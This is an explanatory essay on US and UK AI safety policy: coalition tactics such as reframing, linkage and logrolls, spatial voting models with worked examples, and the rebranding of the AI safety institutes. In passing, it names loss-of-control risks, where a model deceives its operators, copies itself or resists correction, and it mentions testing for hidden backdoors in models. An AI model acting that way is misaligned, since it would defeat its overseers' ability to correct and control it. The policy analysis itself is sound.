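# Linking AI safety rules to national competitiveness in policy coalitions

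## The debate over AI rules and who takes part in it

AI safety rules legally require developers of powerful AI systems to look for severe risks, report them and limit them. In the United States, supporters of these rules seldom have enough votes to pass them on safety grounds alone. Some supporters present the rules as a source of national strength. Others tie them to measures that different groups want, such as limits on chip sales to China or one national standard in place of state laws. Opponents also appeal to national strength, with some success. The federal debate had already stalled over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government when California passed its law on advanced AI in 2025, according to *What is California's AI safety law*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Brookings.

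### What the rules ask of developers

Most of the rules cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. California's SB 53 counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law targets catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025), the legal text in AGORA's public archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or escape its developer's control.

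A large developer's basic duty is to publish a plan explaining how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model from theft. The developer writes the plan and sets the thresholds itself, and the law requires it to follow the plan. It has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The list of reportable incidents is fairly narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) counts only if death or injury follows.

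Outside audits are meant to show whether companies keep to their plans. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to pass a law requiring an audit every year. New York had asked for only one, when a developer becomes large enough to fall under its law, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and its audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so an audit can catch a developer that breaks its promises, but a developer that promised very little will pass.

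Testing AI models before release has been voluntary in the United States. By May 2026 every major American developer had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, examine its models before release, and CAISI had finished more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). A mandatory test would not necessarily be strict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework with a mandatory CAISI test and finds that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The test's effect would therefore depend on how many people CAISI could hire.

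The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House in 2026, contains the strongest power under consideration. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

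### Three meanings of competitiveness

Competitiveness can mean the sales of a country's firms, its technical lead over rivals, or its military advantage. In October 2024 Chatham House, a London think tank, and Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, brought together over 50 British and American policy specialists to work out what the word meant in talk of an "AI race" with China. The organisers noted that most of that talk concerned national security, trade and technical research. The meaning also depended on the country. In London the participants assumed that Britain cannot outcompete China in developing AI and discussed its strengths, such as attracting talent and convening other governments. In Washington some participants familiar with nuclear disarmament worried that a military view of the race would hinder international cooperation on AI.

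Chip sales to China show how much the three meanings of competitiveness can conflict. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, took in $2.4 billion from sales of less-advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026. If competitiveness means sales, selling more of these chips improves it. But Chinese developers need good chips to train good models, so each sale may also shrink the American technical lead.

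Whether selling chips to China reduces the United States' military advantage depends on who buys them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped sending its H200, the most advanced chip it had permission to sell in China.

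The effect on the technical lead is uncertain because chip revenue also pays for the design of the next American chips. No one can check a claim that a measure "helps America compete" until the person making it specifies which kind of competing they mean.

### The groups and what each wants most

Safety advocates want to make a catastrophe less likely, but they disagree about how much to ask for. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Irreplaceable, a new group, wants all frontier development to halt and has just begun a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Both appear in AP's survey of the field, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026).

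China hawks, the politicians and analysts who prioritize limiting China's power, care less about what a model might do by accident than about who owns the chips to train it. For example, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has championed one bill to give American buyers first claim on AI chips and another to keep the better chips out of China.

Populists see AI as very rich companies imposing risks and costs on everybody else. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, and Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology billionaires cannot be trusted to police themselves. On the right, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri supports a bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make the companies behind AI agents liable for hacking incidents. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026),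 a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists that bill among many others and identifies who is proposing them.

Advocates of light regulation want AI to advance quickly and think most rules would slow it down. The most powerful of them, President Donald Trump, has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Many also want preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House both sought this in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Some advocates will accept safety duties in exchange for preemption. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which his office promotes in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* partly as a way to set a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules.

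AI companies differ in their positions on regulation. Frontier companies want freedom to build and, if there must be rules, ones they can accept. Anthropic backed the Illinois audit law and sent people to the signing. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year block on state AI laws "too blunt" and urged Congress to require developers to disclose their tests and risk plans. This position makes commercial as well as moral sense, because the big developers already publish such plans voluntarily and a law would bind their less careful rivals too. It is hard to tell how much regulation the companies as a group would accept. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump that included internal and external safety audits.

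Cloud companies rent out computing power from their data centres, so they want a good supply of chips and a free choice of customers. A rule that gives American buyers priority for chips helps them, but a rule against renting to Chinese developers loses them business. Google and Microsoft have mixed interests because they both run clouds and develop models. Chip makers simply want to sell widely. Banks has accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat his first bill. Restrictions on sales to China could also hurt the companies that supply chip makers with equipment. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon, expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

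### Reframing, linkage, packages and vote trades

A hypothetical bill illustrates how these groups can end up on the same side. Suppose a 100-member legislature is considering a Model Testing Act, which would forbid companies to release a frontier model until a government laboratory has tested whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. The bill needs 51 votes. Forty members support it because they worry about safety, 15 China hawks have no strong view, 20 advocates of light regulation mildly dislike it, and the other 25 firmly oppose it.

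Reframing means describing the same measure as serving a different goal. The sponsors leave the text of the act unchanged, but they now talk about what a hostile state could do with a stolen model, which the laboratory's tests would help to reveal, instead of talking about accidents. If this gives the 15 hawks their own reason to vote yes, the act passes with 55 votes without the sponsors giving them anything in exchange.

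Perhaps the hawks are not convinced. Their real goal is a ban on chip sales to China, and they need help from the 40 to get it. The 40 can then use issue linkage, which means making the decision on one issue depend on the decision on another. They announce that they will support the chip ban only if the Model Testing Act also becomes law. The hawks' opinion of testing has not changed, but they now need the Act to pass in order to win the 40's support for the ban.

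Members can make that link with a package, which puts several measures to a single vote so that they pass or fail together. The sponsors write the testing duty and the chip ban into one bill, so a hawk can no longer vote for the ban without also voting for the testing duty. But a member who hates either measure now has a reason to vote against the whole bill.

In a vote trade, or logroll, each side supports something it does not want in return for something it wants more. The 20 advocates of light regulation would accept testing in return for preemption of state AI laws, and the 40 want testing more than they dislike preemption. If the measures are separate bills, the 20 vote for testing and the 40 vote for preemption, so each bill gets 60 votes. But whoever wins the first vote can break the promise on the second. Putting both measures into one bill removes that danger, which is why logrolls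 often end up as very long bills.

In practice, politicians mix these methods. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects and requires new data centres to have plans to cover their own electricity demand. The package had Democratic and Republican sponsors, and Trump presented it as a way to compete with China, according to Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*. But Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, warned that it amounted to a major rollback of environmental protections. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested a similar approach to AI safety, telling AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's list of AI priorities. That list covers children,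 electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not catastrophic risk.

### How a bill becomes law, and who controls Congress

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate, the two chambers of Congress, introduces a bill, which then usually goes to a committee. The committee's chair decides which bills to consider, and most are never considered. In the House a bill on several subjects may go to several committees, so more chairs can block a package than a simple bill. After the committee stage the two chambers follow different procedures, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. In the House the majority party's leaders choose what comes to a vote, and a simple majority can usually pass it. In the Senate a minority can prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster,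 and ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. Some budget bills are exempt from this rule, but their content is strictly limited.

Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position before it votes.

Few bills on a new subject pass on their own, so members often try to attach them to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is almost certain to pass. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy every year. Fiscal year 2025 was the 64th in a row with such an act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and members often use it to carry legislation that belongs to other committees. Once an attachment is in the final text,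 a senator who dislikes it has to vote against the whole defence bill to stop it, so opponents do better to block it earlier. Nvidia and the White House stopped Banks's first chip bill this way in 2025, but in December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put three chip export bills into the new NDAA.

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections but control them until January 2027. They went into the elections with a 53–47 majority in the Senate and a narrow one in the House, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). Democrats have won 260 of the 435 House seats and will hold 56 in the Senate, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, with Republicans favoured in both. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259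 seats* (2026) attributes the result to anger over prices and the war with Iran, and to concern about corruption. AI also played some part, since 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

The House elects its speaker on 3 January, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, is in line for the post. Bills that have not become law by then lapse because the two-year Congress ends, so a member would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

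In the new House, Democrats could lose 42 of their own votes and still reach the 218 that guarantee a majority. The Senate is harder, because they will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. A simple majority could abolish the filibuster, but Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not committed either way. Trump will still have the veto until January 2029, as Mesa (2026) pointed out in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. If every member votes, an override would need every Democrat, 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

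State legislatures can act without any of these people unless Congress preempts them. Democrats gained six governorships in November and will hold 30. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than the federal government.

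## How adding a second issue changes who wins a vote

The safety advocates in the hypothetical 100-member legislature won by bringing chip exports into a vote about testing AI models. Political scientists analyse moves like this with the spatial model of voting. In this model, a policy is a point on one or more scales, called issue dimensions, and each legislator has a favourite point, called an ideal point. Legislators choosing between two proposals vote for the one nearer their ideal point. When there is only one dimension, the legislator in the middle decides the result. Adding a second dimension usually leaves nobody in the middle, and the result then depends heavily on which proposals come to a vote and in what order.

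### One issue: the median voter decides

Suppose a three-person legislature is voting on how strict AI safety rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. A favours light regulation and prefers a 2. B, a China hawk with little interest in safety, prefers a 3. C, a safety advocate, prefers a 9. Current law is at 2, and C proposes raising it to 6. B's preference is one point from current law and three points from C's proposal, so B votes no along with A, and the proposal loses 2–1.

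C could have won a weaker rule. B prefers any level between 2 and 4 to current law, so a rule at 3, B's favourite level, would pass with votes from B and C. No other level could then replace it, because A and B would vote down anything stricter, and B and C would vote down anything looser. B is the median voter, with as many legislators on one side as on the other, so B's favourite policy beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote.

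The Scottish economist Duncan Black (1948) proved that this works for a committee of any odd size. His main condition is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each member has one favourite and likes proposals less the further they lie from it in either direction. Aldrich, in *Duncan Black*, also lists two procedural conditions: members compare two options at a time, and anyone can propose anything at any time.

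Under the theorem, C can't change the result by feeling more strongly or by moving from 9 to 10. To pass a rule at 6, C has to persuade B to move past 4, wait for an election to replace B with someone stricter, or bring in another issue.

### Heresthetic, and how the United States got its electoral college

The political scientist William Riker spent the last part of his career studying how likely losers escape defeat in this way, a practice he called heresthetic. *William Harrison Riker*, a memoir of him by Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), describes heresthetic as manipulating the structure of issues, and the links between them, for political advantage.

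Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, distinguishes rhetoric, which converts people by argument, from heresthetic, which structures the situation so that they accept the result willingly. In the spatial model, rhetoric tries to move B's ideal point, while heresthetic changes the options and leaves everyone's ideal point where it is. Reframing a safety bill as a defence measure is therefore mostly rhetoric, and combining it with chip controls in one bill is heresthetic.

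*The art of political manipulation* (Riker, 1986) collects twelve cases, including Lincoln's debates with Douglas and the parliamentary trick that defeated the Equal Rights Amendment in Virginia's Senate in 1980. Riker's 1984 article reconstructs another case, showing vote by vote how the Constitutional Convention of 1787 decided who would elect the president.

Each state had one vote, and early on the states voted 8–2 to let the national legislature choose the president. James Wilson and Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania wanted a president independent of the legislature, preferably elected by the people, but they lacked the votes. Riker estimates that at most about 20 of the 42 delegates then in Philadelphia ever supported popular election.

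Morris and his allies repeatedly warned that letting the legislature choose the president would breed "intrigue". They also used procedure. On 17 July, just after reaffirming election by the legislature, the Convention removed the ban on a second term. James McClurg of Virginia then moved to let the president serve during good behaviour, in effect for life. The motion failed 4–6, and Riker calculates that at least six of the delegates who voted for it did not want it. James Madison, one of them, noted that many of its supporters probably meant to alarm the other side. If the legislature was going to choose the president, delegates now had to worry about intrigue at every re-election, and the ways to avoid it were a single term or something close to monarchy.

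Morris still lacked a majority, so he needed allies. On 16 July the small states had won equal representation in the Senate, despite bitter opposition from Morris, Wilson and Madison. Three days later the same men got Pennsylvania and Virginia to support a small-state plan in which state legislatures would choose electors, with extra weight for small states. It passed 6–3, with one state divided. But delegates from distant states complained about the cost of sending electors to the capital, and on 24 July they helped restore election by the national legislature, 7–4.

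The winning side then made the mistake of adding a second issue. On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina proposed that the two houses vote on the president in a joint ballot, which would have made the small states' equal vote in the Senate count for little. The motion passed 7–4, but the dispute about the legislature's power over the president was now also about the large states' power over the small ones. The small states went back to Morris's side, and a vote on using electors tied 4–4. The Convention eventually gave the problem to a committee made up mostly of Morris's allies and small-state delegates.

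The committee came up with the electoral college. Small states got extra electors, distant states could hold their electors' meetings at home, and Congress would have a say only if no candidate won a majority. The Convention approved it 9–2.

Riker found a voting cycle behind the August deadlock, meaning that no option could beat all the others. Election by the legislature had beaten electors, and the joint ballot had beaten election by the legislature without one. But the joint ballot only tied with electors, which weakens the case for a cycle, and the votes came a month apart with different delegates in the room. Riker also admits that he cannot verify his suspicion that Morris planned the July manoeuvre. The voting record more firmly supports the main point, that Morris's side won only when the vote was also about the small states.

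The size of the final victory does not quite fit Riker's own earlier theory. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle explain that, under this theory, politicians should gather just enough votes to win, because each extra supporter requires another concession. But the theory allows for larger coalitions when leaders are unsure how people will vote, and Morris had good reason to be unsure after a summer of reversals.

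### A worked example with two issues

The three-person legislature now has a second scale, for the strictness of controls on chip exports to China. With positions written as (safety, chips), A wants (2,2), B wants (3,9) and C wants (9,6). Current law, the status quo, is also (2,2).

Each legislator wants a package as close as possible to their own position, measured in a straight line. For example, the distance from B to a package at (6,8) is √((6 − 3)² + (8 − 9)²) = √10, or about 3.16.

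| Proposal | Position | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2,2) | 0 | 7.07 | 8.06 |
| Safety alone | (6,2) | 4.00 | 7.62 | 5.00 |
| P: safety and chips | (6,8) | 7.21 | 3.16 | 3.61 |
| Q: chips alone | (2,8) | 6.00 | 1.41 | 7.28 |
| R: mild version of both | (4,3) | 2.24 | 6.08 | 5.83 |

Safety alone still loses to the status quo, because A and B are both closer to current law. Package P combines the same safety rule with strict chip controls, and it beats the status quo with the votes of B and C. No one's preferences have changed, but B accepts more safety regulation than B would like in order to get the chip controls.

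But an amendment can defeat P. Suppose A proposes removing the safety rule and keeping the chip controls, which gives Q. B gladly supports this. A dislikes chip controls but prefers them alone to having both measures, so Q beats P, 2–1.

C has now lost the safety rule and has a reason to deal with A. They agree on R, a mild safety rule with very light chip controls, and R beats Q with their two votes. B, who has lost nearly all the chip controls, can then offer C the original package, P, again. B and C both prefer P to R, so the legislature returns to P. All three possible pairs have now formed a majority, and each has replaced the package chosen by the one before. If legislators always vote for the nearer option, whichever of P, Q and R enters the voting last will win.

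C might try to prevent all this by threatening to block chip controls unless safety is included. B should not believe the threat, because the table shows that C is 7.28 away from Q and 8.06 away from the status quo. If chips alone came to a vote against current law, C would do better by voting yes. B can therefore refuse the package, bring up Q and count on C's support.

The threat would be credible if C cared less about chips. Q and the status quo have the same safety level, so C's choice between them depends only on whether C's preferred chip level is above or below 5, the halfway mark. If C were at (9,4) instead of (9,6), C would vote against Q. Q would then fail, P would still beat the status quo, and B would need the package. So safety advocates who share the hawks' goal have less bargaining power over them than those who don't. C could also make the threat credible by building a reputation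 for carrying out threats even when doing so leaves C worse off, but that takes repeated dealings with the same people.

### Why no policy is safe from every majority

The numbers in the example are invented, but the circle does not depend on those particular numbers. Aldrich recounts that Black himself found the problem in 1951, in work with R. A. Newing on three voters and two issues. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out the restrictive conditions that voters' positions must meet for one policy to go undefeated against every alternative.

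*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller 1989) gives a geometrical version of Plott's result for an odd number of voters who each have a different ideal point and always prefer the nearer policy. A median line is a line across the map with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. There are many such lines, and a policy is unbeatable only if all of them pass through it. In the example, the three sides of the triangle ABC are all median lines. No point lies on all three, so every policy loses to some other policy.

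A policy stays in place only if the voters who want to move it in any direction are matched by an equal number who want to move it in exactly the opposite direction. With one issue there are only two directions, so the median voter's position balances easily, but adding a second issue creates infinitely many. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended Plott's condition to a continuous distribution of voters and described it as extremely restrictive.

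The condition would hold if B were at (5.5, 4), exactly halfway along the line from A to C. R would then beat both P and Q, and B's ideal point would beat every other policy, including R. If B were even slightly off the line, then strictly speaking every policy would lose to some other policy.

Richard McKelvey showed that if no policy is unbeatable, a chain of majority votes can usually lead from almost any policy to almost any other. His 1976 proof assumed that voters prefer whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) relies on much weaker assumptions: preferences have no sudden jumps, and no two people's preferences match exactly in any neighbourhood of the map. The chain can even end at a policy that everybody likes less than some alternative. Q is a mild case, since all three legislators prefer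 (2.8,7.9).

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) observed in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that some scholars took these results to rule out a science of politics altogether, while others were less worried. There are good reasons to be less worried. McKelvey proved that a chain of votes exists, but someone still has to steer the legislature along it. According to Feld and colleagues, this requires that the person setting the agenda know everyone's preferences, that voters be willing to switch for tiny improvements, and that there be no limit on how many proposals come up or how widely they differ.

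Feld and colleagues also found a strong pull towards the centre. They measure it with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. When the yolk is small, leading a legislature to an extreme policy takes a very long agenda or huge swings back and forth. In the example, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle. Its radius of about 2.1 is large on a ten-point scale, which helps explain why only three votes complete the cycle.

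Legislators can also look ahead. Suppose the agenda puts P against Q, the winner against R, and the winner of that against the status quo. If everyone votes for the nearer option each time, Q beats P and R beats Q, so R becomes law. But B can see that R will become law if Q wins the first vote, and B likes R much less than P. B therefore votes for P over Q, even though Q is B's favourite of the three. P then beats R and the status quo, so the package passes because B wanted to prevent a deal between A and C.

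### How legislative rules stop the circle

The economist Gordon Tullock asked why real legislatures don't cycle endlessly from one policy to another. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast answered that legislative rules restrict which options members can compare. A policy can survive even when a majority would prefer an alternative, as long as no one can put that alternative to a vote. They called this a structure-induced equilibrium. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, a study of party government in the House, calls it the best-known rejoinder to the instability theorems. On Shepsle and Weingast's account, stability comes from limits on what members can bargain over, not from bargaining and vote trading themselves.

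Committees are one such limit. Suppose one committee handles safety and another handles chips, and amendments must stay on the subject of the bill. The legislature then decides each issue separately, and the median voter's position wins on each. B is the median on safety, at 3, and C is the median on chips, at 6, so the result is (3,6). A and C would both prefer R, C only slightly, but R changes both issues at once, so it never comes to a vote. C does much worse under this result than under the package, at a distance of 6 instead of 3.61, so a safety advocate in C's position should want both issues in one bill.

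Agenda control can matter even more. Imagine that a committee chair can offer a single bill, which the legislature must accept or reject without changes:

- If A is the chair, nothing reaches the floor, because A already has the ideal law.
- If B is the chair, B offers (3,9). C votes for it, since it is 6.71 away from C and current law is 8.06 away.
- If C is the chair, C offers (9,6). B votes for it, since it is 6.71 away from B and current law is 7.07 away.

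The legislators and their preferences are the same each time, but safety rules end up at 2, 3 or 9. The rules are far stricter when C is the chair than in package P. The transfer of committee chairs to the Democrats in January 2027 could therefore affect AI safety law more than any change in members' opinions about it.

The up-or-down vote protects whatever is in the final bill. A can offer Q and win if members can amend P, but P passes if they can only accept or reject it. The final vote on the annual defence bill works roughly like this. Feld and colleagues point out that British and American procedure normally puts the status quo last in the voting, so the winner must beat current law. That rules out safety alone, but not P, Q or R. They also describe a 1984 result by Shepsle and Weingast that if everyone knows the agenda in advance and voters look ahead, the agenda setter cannot pass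 a policy that loses both to the status quo and to everything that beats the status quo.

Requiring more than a simple majority also helps. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) proved in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that, under certain conditions, no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite policy. The Senate's 60-vote threshold for ending debate is slightly too low for the theorem to apply, but the filibuster still makes each step in the cycle harder. It also makes current law harder to change at all. In the three-person legislature, for example, a unanimity rule would let A block any change.

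The obvious weakness in this answer is that a legislature chooses its own rules. The House adopts its rules by majority vote at the start of each Congress, and its leaders regularly write special rules for debating important bills. A majority that badly wants Q can try to change the rule that protects P. But that takes an extra step, and members may want to keep the rule for other bills. Krehbiel corrected some of Shepsle's simplifications in *Sophisticated Committees and Structure-Induced Equilibria in Congress* and still found the theory useful for explaining why congressional decisions last.

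### Is real voting one-dimensional?

Most of this geometry may matter little in practice. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who estimated legislators' positions from recorded votes in Congress, found that a single left–right scale accounts for the great majority of those votes. A plausible reason is that party leaders control the agenda and reward loyalty, so a member who votes with the party on taxes will probably vote with it on chips too. If everyone's positions lie along one line, the median voter decides again, however many issues there are, as happened when B moved to (5.5,4).

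The persistence of parties also counts against the more extreme versions of the theory. Majorities in Congress do not constantly dissolve and re-form around new policies, though the instability theorems seem to predict that they would.

But recorded votes are a biased sample, because they cover only the questions that leaders allowed onto the floor. Leaders have good reason to hold back issues that split their own party, and votes on those issues are the most likely to reveal a second dimension. So when recorded votes split neatly between left and right, the record alone can't show whether legislators disagree only along that line or leaders have kept their other disagreements from reaching a vote.

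AI does not yet fit neatly on the left–right scale. Republicans Jim Banks, Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley and Jay Obernolte have backed such different AI measures that it is hard to rank them from left to right. However, sponsoring a bill carries little political risk, and it reveals less about a member's position than voting against party leaders does.

The two-dimensional model is therefore a reasonable guide to AI policy as long as the parties have no settled positions on it, but that may change. If safety rules become a Democratic cause and Republican leaders demand unity against them, B will vote with A on the package too, and P will lose 2–1, just as safety alone did.

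## Presenting safety as security and national leadership

B, the China hawk in the three-person legislature, accepts safety rules only up to level 4, so C's rule at 6 fails. C could win B's vote by adding chip controls to the bill, or avoid that concession by giving B a different reason to want the bill as it stands. If B comes to see safety tests as protection against foreign spies, B's favourite level may rise from 3 to 5, and the rule at 6 then passes. Opponents have used the same method at least as skilfully, by arguing that safety rules weaken the country.

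### How a frame changes an opinion

Political psychologists call this emphasis framing. A speaker stresses one of several considerations that bear on a question, and listeners then give it more weight, even if they learn nothing new. Ordinary persuasion tries to change what people believe, for example by showing them that a test catches dangerous models.

In their 2007 review *Framing Theory*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman model a person's attitude to a policy as Σ vᵢwᵢ, where vᵢ is how good or bad the policy looks on consideration i, and wᵢ is the weight of that consideration. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to a China hawk's attitude to the Model Testing Act.

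| Consideration | Value (v) | Weight when the talk is of accidents | Weight when the talk is of stolen models | Weight when the talk is of a race with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to American developers | −5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Protection against accidents | +2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Knowing what a thief could do with a model | +6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Attitude to the act** | | **−0.7** | **+1.2** | **−2.1** |

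The hawk has the same beliefs about the act in all three columns, but moves from mild opposition to support after hearing about stolen models, and to firm opposition after hearing about a race.

In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold a rally, and the researchers attributed the effect largely to how important students considered public order.

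Framing has limits, since stressing theft won't persuade a listener who thinks theft is irrelevant. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found in 2004 that people who heard two opposing frames tended to fall back on the values they already held. Members of Congress hear both sides of most bills, and their aides can look up who proposed the idea last year, so framing probably influences them less than it influences students in a laboratory.

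### Britain: from safety to security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and do research. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four subjects for its first tests:

- uses of AI that could help criminals or weapon makers
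- effects on society, including biased outputs and damage to democracy
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- loss of control, meaning that a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists correction

The institute was never a regulator and had no say over whether a company could release a model. The founding paper put both safety and security within its scope, so its security work began before "security" was in its name.

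Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. A few days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Kyle added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, starting with AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presents these changes as a way to speed up the use of AI by raising public confidence in it. It announces the new name alongside a deal to explore how Anthropic's models could improve public services.

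Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias from that work. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) calls the decision backpedalling on the 2023 pledge. Kyle defended it by saying that other parts of the department were handling bias, for example through a competition for technical ways to reduce discrimination.

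Loss of control is harder to present as a security issue because it involves no enemy or criminal. Kyle's public announcement mentioned hackers and fraudsters but not this older worry. Ten days later, however, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee, which supervises the institute, that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. In emphasis framing, speakers often stress different considerations to different audiences while leaving the programme mostly unchanged.

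The institute has done well since. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which would have suited its old name equally well. OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding several vulnerabilities in their published reports on recent models. The new name may have helped to protect it under a government that wanted growth, but good staff and a large budget would also explain its success.

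### The United States: from safety to innovation

The American institute started at about the same time, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2024 strategy rested on two principles: that beneficial AI depends on safety, and that safety depends on science.

By early 2025 "safety" had become a partisan word in Washington. According to Kraus, many Republicans associated it with Biden-era work on race, gender and misinformation, and Senator Ted Cruz therefore accused one AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards". In March NIST told its partner scientists to delete "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, from the German Marshall Fund think tank.

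On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, then gave the centre mostly national security tasks, listed in full in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether models could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or chemical weapons. It would now also look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, track how American systems compare with those of rivals, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

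That last task gave an office founded to advance the science of safety a new duty to oppose some safety rules abroad. Lutnick also told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples did not include loss of control.

The testing itself continued. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said at the time that developers often gave the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could assess their capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the centre's core function as largely unchanged since the Biden administration.

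CAISI's position in the government was much weaker than this suggests. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI had little influence that summer when the administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, although the centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

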